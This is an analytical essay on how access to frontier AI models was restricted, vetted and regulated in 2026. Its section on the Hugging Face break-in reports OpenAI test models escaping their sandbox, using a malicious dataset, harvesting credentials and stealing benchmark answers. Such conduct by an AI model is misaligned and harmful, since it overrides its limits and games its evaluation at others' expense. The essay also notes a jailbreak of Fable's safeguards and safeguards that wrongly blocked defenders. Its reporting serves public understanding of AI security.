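Protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". The former White House adviser Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to justify monopolies. Howard, who had warned in 2023 that insiders would use their full models to build the next ones, wrote that Anthropic was now doing this while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objects much more strongly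 to the hidden limit than to the visible filters, which it calls frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles.

Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June, two days after the release. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be told, as already happened in biology and cybersecurity. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It had expected a hidden one to be quicker to build and to interrupt fewer harmless requests.

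The hidden limit applied to people who wanted help building a model, whether or not they planned to train it on Fable's answers. The Stimson Center essay mistakenly describes the limit as a safeguard against distillation, but Anthropic's system card lists distillation among the subjects for which Fable notified users of the switch.

The limit became visible but stayed in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it, while *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, defends a company's right to stop its best model from helping competitors. That position is commercially reasonable, but this limit supports the fear of a monopoly more directly than the filters on biology or hacking do, because it denies outsiders help that could let them catch up with Anthropic.

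### Refused help during an attack

In July 2026, safeguards on hosted models hindered people investigating a break-in. The attack had started inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can carry out advanced attacks. It had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to measure the most they could do.

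The test environment had no direct internet connection and could only request software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test.

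OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The models collected credentials and spread through several internal groups of computers over a weekend. OpenAI later established that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

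Hugging Face's own AI monitoring had detected the attack. Its staff then had to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events, including decoys meant to mislead them. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack and list every credential the intruder had touched, which meant giving the agents real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face, which did not name the providers, wrote that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

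The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. With its help they did in hours what would usually have taken days. The credentials and the attacker's data also stayed inside the company.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agent was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own, and it accepted Hugging Face into its programme for vetted defenders.

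The case quickly became part of the argument over American safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief adviser on AI, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said these models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face was more cautious in its own account, saying the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack.

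Hugging Face's reading fits the facts better than Sacks's. The safeguards on public models had no effect on this attack, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened them for its test. They did slow the defence, which is a reason to give defenders another version but doesn't show that everyone should have it. A version for vetted users might well have analysed the log, but Hugging Face would have needed approval before the break-in to use it that weekend.

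Sacks's argument has a further difficulty. On 17 July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.2 that listed the model's willingness to help develop attacks as a safety concern. Afonin (2026) points out in *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* that this same willingness made the model useful to the defenders. CAISI rated the model's cyber abilities as comparable to those of the older Claude Opus 4.6, which was evidently enough for sorting through the log. Finding a new flaw in well-tested software may need a much stronger model.

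### Altered models and political restrictions

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 without having to remove its refusals. Other people publish copies of open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 of these copies in July. Many are probably versions of the same few originals, so the total is better evidence of demand than of variety.

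Someone who finds Fable's filters intolerable can download one of these altered models, but it will usually be less capable than Fable. That may be a good trade for writing violent fiction, but it is a worse one for designing a drug, where the user needs both fewer refusals and the strongest model.

Chinese models that readily help with computer security may still avoid or distort political subjects. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but Perplexity also considered the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 serious enough to remove.

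American developers face political pressure as well. A July 2025 executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell other models to the public.

The classifiers Anthropic announced for Fable do not cover political opinions, so approval for Mythos should make little difference to how the model discusses an election. There is no evidence that vetted customers get franker political answers, though people who dislike Claude's answers may have a fair complaint.

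### The work that loses most

People who design drugs or study viruses lose the most, because the filters cover the central part of their work. The public version of Fable will explain how a virus enters a cell, but it sends requests for help with professional virus research to an Opus model. Biologists who have not been admitted to a vetting programme therefore cannot use the biology abilities that Anthropic advertises most.

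Penetration testers are the next worst off, since they have to prove that an attack works and Fable will not write the exploit. Programmers who check their own source code for flaws were almost as badly off in June, but Fable has been able to help them since September. People responding to a break-in are harder to rank. Their work is defensive, but they have to show a model the attacker's commands, and they have no time to appeal when a filter wrongly flags them as the attacker.

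The few developers trying to build a rival to Claude also lose help with their main task. "Censored" is a poor description of Fable 5.2 for teachers, accountants, novelists and most programmers, because on nearly everything they ask, they get the same model that an approved laboratory uses. A filter may occasionally interrupt them for no good reason.

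## Who is let in first, and who decides

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and others spent the next two months lobbying to join them. Security companies now compete for access to models as well as on talent, data and equipment, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. The US government began to influence who got access in June, when it asked developers for early access of its own and then barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

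### The partners Anthropic chose

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took part in Project Glasswing, and Leicht described the early partners as a limited selection of American corporations. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Others maintained software that companies and governments around the world rely on. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

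Anthropic picked organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Because this test measures how many people depend on an organisation rather than its wealth, a nonprofit with three employees could pass if most of the world's phones ran its code, while a private bank with a few thousand rich clients would probably fail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new members included nonprofits that write widely used software. But most organisations that 100 million people depend on are large companies, so in practice the test favoured them.

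Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic applied the test, because Anthropic declined to name the new members. A security company left out in June could not tell whether it was too small, had weak security, or had lobbied less well than a competitor. Being left out mattered because a rival with Mythos might find flaws and build products that the excluded company could not match. Axios notes that selective access also lets developers earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

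### OpenAI's banks and its individual members

OpenAI opened its programme for vetted defenders, then called Trusted Access for Cyber, in February and began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April. Individuals could apply online with a photo of a government-issued ID, and companies applied through their OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

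The organisations OpenAI chose to name were much more prominent. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17, all of them American. Eight are large financial companies: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. The others are technology and security companies, including Nvidia, Oracle and smaller specialists such as SpecterOps. The list includes no hospitals, universities or water companies.

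Individuals who passed the identity check got less access than selected organisations could. By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which it illustrated with a known flaw in a widely used web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploited the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the program but refused to run it against a live machine. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also ran it, but OpenAI offered that version only to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

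OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company did not intend the first version to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. A verified freelancer therefore had a model about as capable as the one a power company used, though it refused more requests. People outside Glasswing were worse off, because Anthropic sold them no model as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks.

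### Small firms, volunteers and universities

Small security firms with a good reputation did fairly well. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for using its models and gave some of the first to Socket and Semgrep, which check the outside code that companies build into their products. Calif and Trail of Bits, which employ specialists in finding flaws, also received credits. OpenAI wanted further applicants to have a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure, so a new firm without one would have had trouble qualifying.

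OpenAI helped open-source maintainers mainly with security tools and credits, rather than access to its most permissive models. By April, its Codex for Open Source programme had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 projects. Selected maintainers of critical projects could also get credits and conditional access to Codex Security, a tool that proposes repairs. Anthropic included some nonprofits that maintain important code in its June expansion and promised to give other maintainers priority later. For overworked maintainers, the shortage of paid staff was probably a bigger problem than being left out of Glasswing.

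A small hospital or bank usually needs somebody to protect it rather than a model to experiment with. Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing budgets and left unclear how agencies would pay for the extra services. The agency that had to arrange them also faced the proposed $700 million cut.

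Universities were a low priority. In June, Anthropic said it would next favour infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Academics who studied computer security could verify their identity with OpenAI like anyone else, but OpenAI did not offer free laboratory accounts until October, and then only to American universities.

### The countries that got in

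Anthropic did not publish the names of the countries in its June expansion. The Financial Times obtained 14 of them from a person familiar with the matter, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All are on good terms with the United States, and all except India are rich. The list, which is incomplete, includes no country in Africa or Latin America.

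Anthropic's test may partly explain this, since a national electricity company in a country of ten million people cannot put 100 million people at risk by itself. But New Zealand is on the list with only about five million people. The New Zealand members may write software that people use abroad, or Anthropic may have made exceptions, since its estimate applied to most partners, not all.

Countries without a partner are in much the same position as small hospitals. A ministry in Nairobi benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but nobody in Glasswing is likely to check the tax software the ministry commissioned from a local company. Anthropic said it intended to expand much further abroad, but ten days later the US government made that harder.

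### The order of 2 June

The government already had some early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, examine major new models before and after release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar promises, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump then postponed an executive order on the subject and signed a milder version on 2 June. It set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the change a victory for the industry.

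The order concerns "covered frontier models" but does not define the term. Officials were to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. A developer could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days, and could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

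*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, places the 30-day period before a model's release to the trusted partners. News reports often described it as the 30 days before public release. Under this arrangement, the government sees a model first, selected companies get it next, and the public gets it last.

Developers did not have to take part, and the order ruled out using it to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service saw this as a weakness because a major developer could decline. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum that told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The government wanted these models for its own work as well as for testing.

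### Twelve June to the first of July

The directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after it released them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for Americans too. Its other models stayed available, so Glasswing partners abroad could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

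The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials were worried about the Amazon researchers' method for getting past Fable's safeguards. Officials had been concerned since April that hackers could use models like Mythos to attack critical networks. Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon, though Sacks thought there was "some truth" in the warning.

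Anthropic objected that the method revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet stop every jailbreak, so if every developer had to recall a model over such a narrow one, nearly all new releases would halt. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent procedure.

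Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. In ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he says "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He called it "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration wanted to beat China.

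Anthropic's later tests supported Stamos's view, but officials might still have argued that a bypass found within three days of release could be the first of several, and that a short pause would give them time to check. That would have been a reason to suspend Fable for everyone, but it does not explain a ban on foreigners, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for a few more days. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense only if officials trusted the chosen organisations more than they trusted Fable's filters.

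OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day and, at the administration's request, limited it to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. ABC News reported that the administration had approved them. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. If OpenAI just sent officials a list, it had more control over access than if it needed their consent for each name.

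OpenAI had judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It accepted a phased release because it was unsure what the model could do when combined with other tools, but said government control of access should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The framework promised in the 2 June order did not yet exist, so both companies were negotiating release terms without published rules. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

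The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and reserve computing power for government testing. Researchers at the government's testing centre, CAISI, examined Fable's safeguards with and without the stricter July filter and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

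Fable returned to customers worldwide on 1 July, but not everyone who had used Mythos 5 got it back, because Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over its foreign partners and the remaining American ones. A foreign company that Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing now also needed the government's agreement.

### A secret framework and a public accord

The White House presented its review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. It decided not to publish the framework and kept the list of trusted partners secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook".

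The framework apparently covers only closed models. Companies that publish weights could benefit because they avoid a month of review, or they could lose out if customers come to prefer models that the government has examined. Smaller developers feared the second result, and some did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The review may also limit a developer's own employees from using the model while officials test it, which would reduce the advantage that staff normally have over customers, at least for a few weeks.

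On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework. Its members praised the administration's efforts to advance AI but wanted the government to develop its review process in the open (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, had already called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge instead of the national security services.

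Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The six leaders agreed to monitor what their models can do and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would test them, and an independent board committee would oversee the work.

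Neither Mascellino's account nor Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions any commitment about who gets access. A company could follow the accord while selling its best model to everyone or keeping it for itself. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it created no legal duties, and Deutscher notes that the companies already did several of the things they promised. An outside auditor might eventually confirm that a company's vetting works as described, but would have no authority under the accord to admit a hospital the company had rejected.

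### What the Pentagon could not get

Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms for using Claude on classified systems. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

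Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

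The dispute suggests that the most powerful customer does not always get the model it wants. The government punished Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon still did not get Claude on those terms. It found another supplier in OpenAI, which signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. One developer's refusal therefore has limited effect while a competitor is willing to sell something similar.

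The government had more success in June, when it wanted to stop access rather than obtain it. An export control took effect within hours, and Anthropic complied despite disagreeing. The government can cut off almost everyone's access to a hosted model faster than it can make the developer supply one without conditions.

### Price, identity, nationality and political favour

Price explains little about who got into these programmes. Anthropic charges approved customers $8 for every million tokens Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Reading ten million tokens and writing one million costs $120, which a small security firm can afford, although thorough searches cost far more. Money helps applicants mainly by paying for the credentials they need.

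An organisation's identity matters more. Anthropic's early choices favoured organisations that were already important, and OpenAI gave its first credits to firms known for security work. Someone excluded for lack of a track record can build one, but this may take years and may require access to the model.

People excluded by nationality can do nothing about it. The June directive applied equally to a foreign intelligence officer, a French hospital and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's head office. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If they build such checks, American customers could keep their access during a future ban, and the government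 would probably face less pressure to end it.

Political favour is the hardest of these to prove. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank closely associated with the Democrats, warns that the administration could secretly give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The think tank presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened. It also concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos.

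The administration's treatment of Anthropic somewhat supports the suspicion. It withdrew Fable over a demonstration but left GPT-5.5 on sale, though that model could reproduce the demonstration. The California court found retaliation in a related dispute. But the administration also delayed OpenAI's next model two weeks later, despite its better relationship with OpenAI, and allowed Fable back while the Pentagon case continued. Hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials quicker to act in June, but it cannot explain the whole policy.

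There is no public evidence that officials chose individual customers for their politics. Outsiders cannot rule it out, because neither OpenAI's roughly 20 early customers nor the government's trusted partners had been named when critics raised the problem in August.

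## How long the head start lasts

About 20 customers had GPT-5.6 Sol to themselves for 13 days in the summer of 2026. The partners in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Anthropic sold the public a comparable model. Later head starts have mostly been shorter, but people outside the vetting programmes still cannot get help writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack.

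### From selected users to everyone

The table shows the time from the day selected outsiders got a model (for GPT-2, the day OpenAI announced it) to the day ordinary customers could use that model or its replacement.

| Model | Selected users | Public | Days | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | Same weights, free to download, no safeguards |
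| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 | Newer weights, more safeguards |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 | Same weights, more safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 | Same model, broadly the same safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 | Same weights, more safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Paid plans within days | A few; over 90 for free users | Same model, more safeguards |
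| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 | Same weights, more safeguards |

OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions in February 2019. It released larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the delay to general precaution, because OpenAI did not know what would happen once anybody could produce fluent text. The public eventually got everything OpenAI had held back, which has not happened with any of the 2026 models in the table. GPT-3 took longer to reach everyone. OpenAI kept a waiting list from June 2020 to November 2021, though it let many people in during that time.

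Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. On 9 June it released a new model instead, and described the Mythos 5 version as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Fable 5 customers had therefore caught up with the Glasswing partners for work the filters didn't affect. Anyone who didn't use Fable 5 in the three days before the government's June order had to wait until 1 July, 85 days after the Glasswing announcement.

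Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that Anthropic was selling a public version less than three months after it had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The partners' head start would have been longer if the company had waited for more precise filters.

OpenAI gave some partners early access to GPT-5.6 Sol but did not promise them fewer refusals. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it warned them that its safeguards might block legitimate work and said the preview would help it find out how often. The newsletter writer ndurner, in *GPT 5.6 release*, gives 9 July as the date of general release. OpenAI also planned to offer a much faster version on Cerebras chips that month, but only to selected customers until it had more capacity.

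How long customers wait for GPT-6 Astra depends on what they pay. OpenAI promised it to paying customers within days of the Daybreak organisations getting it, though the exact delay for each plan is unclear. Free users still did not have it in early December. Axios reported that the Daybreak organisations had also waited, because OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests.

Anthropic has since released its restricted and public versions together. It did so with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, according to TechSpot, and again with the November models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

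### Longer waits for particular abilities

The 63-day figure applies to general work. The public could not use a Mythos-class model to search source code for flaws until Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, 147 days after the Glasswing partners got access to one. Anthropic notes that Opus 5 already allowed this kind of search, which made the delay less serious.

Defenders whom Anthropic had not picked waited about six months to use Mythos to write exploits. In June, Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that there was no clear timeline for a wider programme. The company made Mythos available through its verification programme in October. The public was still waiting on 5 December, 242 days after the Glasswing announcement, and Anthropic has set no date for public access.

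Vetted biologists also waited longer than Anthropic had suggested. On 9 June the company said some biomedical researchers could join a programme "in the coming weeks", but in August it was still setting one up.

### How soon a rival matched Mythos Preview

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI took between one and five months from April to reach comparable performance, depending on the test.

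The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its first tests of GPT-5.5 by early May, about four weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and OpenAI was selling the model to the public that month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview on contained tasks, such as working out how a program functions or attacking a website. AISI estimates that six of the tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours.

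AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5, the public model, did the same on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. The public model had nearly caught up on this test, but the tasks were too easy to show which model was better.

AISI's "cyber ranges" are harder. Each simulates a company network with nobody defending it, and the model has to carry out a long attack after an initial break-in. On a range with 32 steps, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. But Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

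These range results came from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its training, which did better than the one AISI tested first. A restricted model can therefore improve without a new release. If Glasswing partners received such an update, their head start grew in a way that release dates don't show.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* shows that GPT-5.5 was still well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed or closed that gap. OpenAI reported that Sol was "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, while writing about a third as many tokens. Sol went on general sale 93 days after the Glasswing announcement.

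OpenAI ran that comparison itself, and Sol did not match everything Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some pieces of an attack but did not build a complete one unaided. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major browsers and operating systems on its own. The companies may have tested under different conditions, so this is weaker evidence of a gap than a shared test would be.

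OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first of its models that the company judged potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It came out 149 days after Mythos Preview. Five months is therefore a cautious estimate of OpenAI's delay, and three months is reasonable if ExploitBench measures the abilities that matter. Open-weight models take longer, and AISI estimates their lag at four to seven months.

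Within months, OpenAI also had a model with skills similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Customers could buy this model, Sol, in July, but OpenAI had trained it to refuse prohibited attack work and ran filters on its answers, so the public still didn't have the same access to those skills as the Glasswing partners.

### From internal use to release

A developer's staff get a model before anyone else, but companies rarely say how much earlier. Mythos Preview is the clearest case. Anthropic gave many of its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review before internal use. The staff had the model 42 days before the Glasswing partners did, and 105 days before the public could buy Fable 5.

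Outsiders learned the February date only in April. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model discussed in Anthropic's latest risk report, so readers would not have known that staff already had, or would soon have, a significantly stronger one.

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. More recently, the July attack on Hugging Face involved an internal OpenAI prototype stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI had the prototype at least 49 days before it released Astra. The prototype may have been an early version of Astra or a model that OpenAI never released.

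Anthropic also used its November models before selling them. It says that during testing they helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. They also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. Anthropic did not give dates for this work. An unreleased Anthropic model helped prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. It could have been Mythos 5.2 shortly before its release, or a newer model. The zeros in the table therefore describe only the models that Anthropic had announced.

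Even when a company needs the time for testing, engineers who use the model for their own work in the meantime gain from it.

### Shorter delays and faster progress

The head start for general work shrank from 63 days in the spring of 2026 to 13 in early summer, and from September it was a few days at most for paying customers. These figures come from only six releases by two companies.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Anthropic's three same-day releases all follow from one decision to put filters around a single model and sell it in two versions. Once those filters worked well enough, the company had no safety reason to make the public wait for the next upgrade. OpenAI's 13-day delay came from a government request, so it is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would have waited by choice.

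Long delays could return if a new model poses a new danger. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. If a later model crosses that threshold and the existing filters are not good enough, the company may again give it to selected users first.

Days also understate how much a head start is worth when models improve faster. AISI measures progress by the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, using the time a human expert would need. If that length doubles every T months, a model from d months later can handle tasks longer by a factor of

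2^(d/T)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time, T, at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. A three-month head start amounts to a factor of about 1.3 at the older pace and about 1.6 at the newer one. Progress that took 102 days at the older pace takes 60 days at the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

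The head start has fallen from 63 days to almost none, a drop too large for faster progress to offset. The public's wait for exploit writing, though, grows longer every day, and the model available to vetted users keeps improving. Anthropic found that its September models matched or beat Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests, and that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of them.

### The forecast eight months later

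The boldest forecast of April 2026, that the public would probably never again have the strongest model of its day, was wrong for general work within 63 days. Anybody could buy Fable 5, which matched Mythos 5 except where its filters applied and led on nearly all the tests that Anthropic ran, including comparisons with models from OpenAI and Google.

The forecast has been right so far about cybersecurity and biology. On cyber tasks, Fable 5 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. The public still cannot get this kind of help from Fable, but that depends on the filters holding. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, and found none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

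The forecast holds by the forecaster's own standard, which counted a weakened public version as a success. But by that standard it describes a loss of access in only a few subjects, not the general loss that made it alarming. For most work, the gap between the restricted and public versions has nearly closed, although the forecaster expected customers to fall further behind. Eight months is too short to confirm "never" even for cybersecurity, where Anthropic has already relaxed one restriction.

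The head start that developers' own staff get is the hardest to judge. Staff are known to have had Mythos Preview 42 days before the Glasswing partners got it, and the interval was at least 49 days for Astra. Both are about as long as a company might need for testing. There is no public evidence that either company has kept a finished and much stronger model to itself for longer, but a company doing so would have little reason to announce it. Outsiders could also measure this head start if developers routinely published the date staff first used each model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

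## Leaks, thefts and copying

Between 2022 and 2024, people published the weights of at least five well-known AI models without permission. The most important leak was of Meta's LLaMA, which spread online a week after Meta announced it. None of the five was the strongest model of its day. Judging by public evidence, rival companies have learned more from closed models by querying them than by stealing them.

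### The models that leaked

Developers usually give a model's size in parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights.

| Leak | Model | Parameters | Who already had the weights | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | About 1 billion | Researchers, shortly before publication | Among the best image generators |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image model | About 1 billion | NovelAI | Among the best for anime-style pictures |
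| March 2023 | LLaMA | Up to 65 billion | Approved researchers | Level with strong research models, behind GPT-4 |
| January 2024 | Miqu, from Mistral | 70 billion | An early customer | Among the best models people could download, behind GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Meta and its launch partners | Close to the best closed models |

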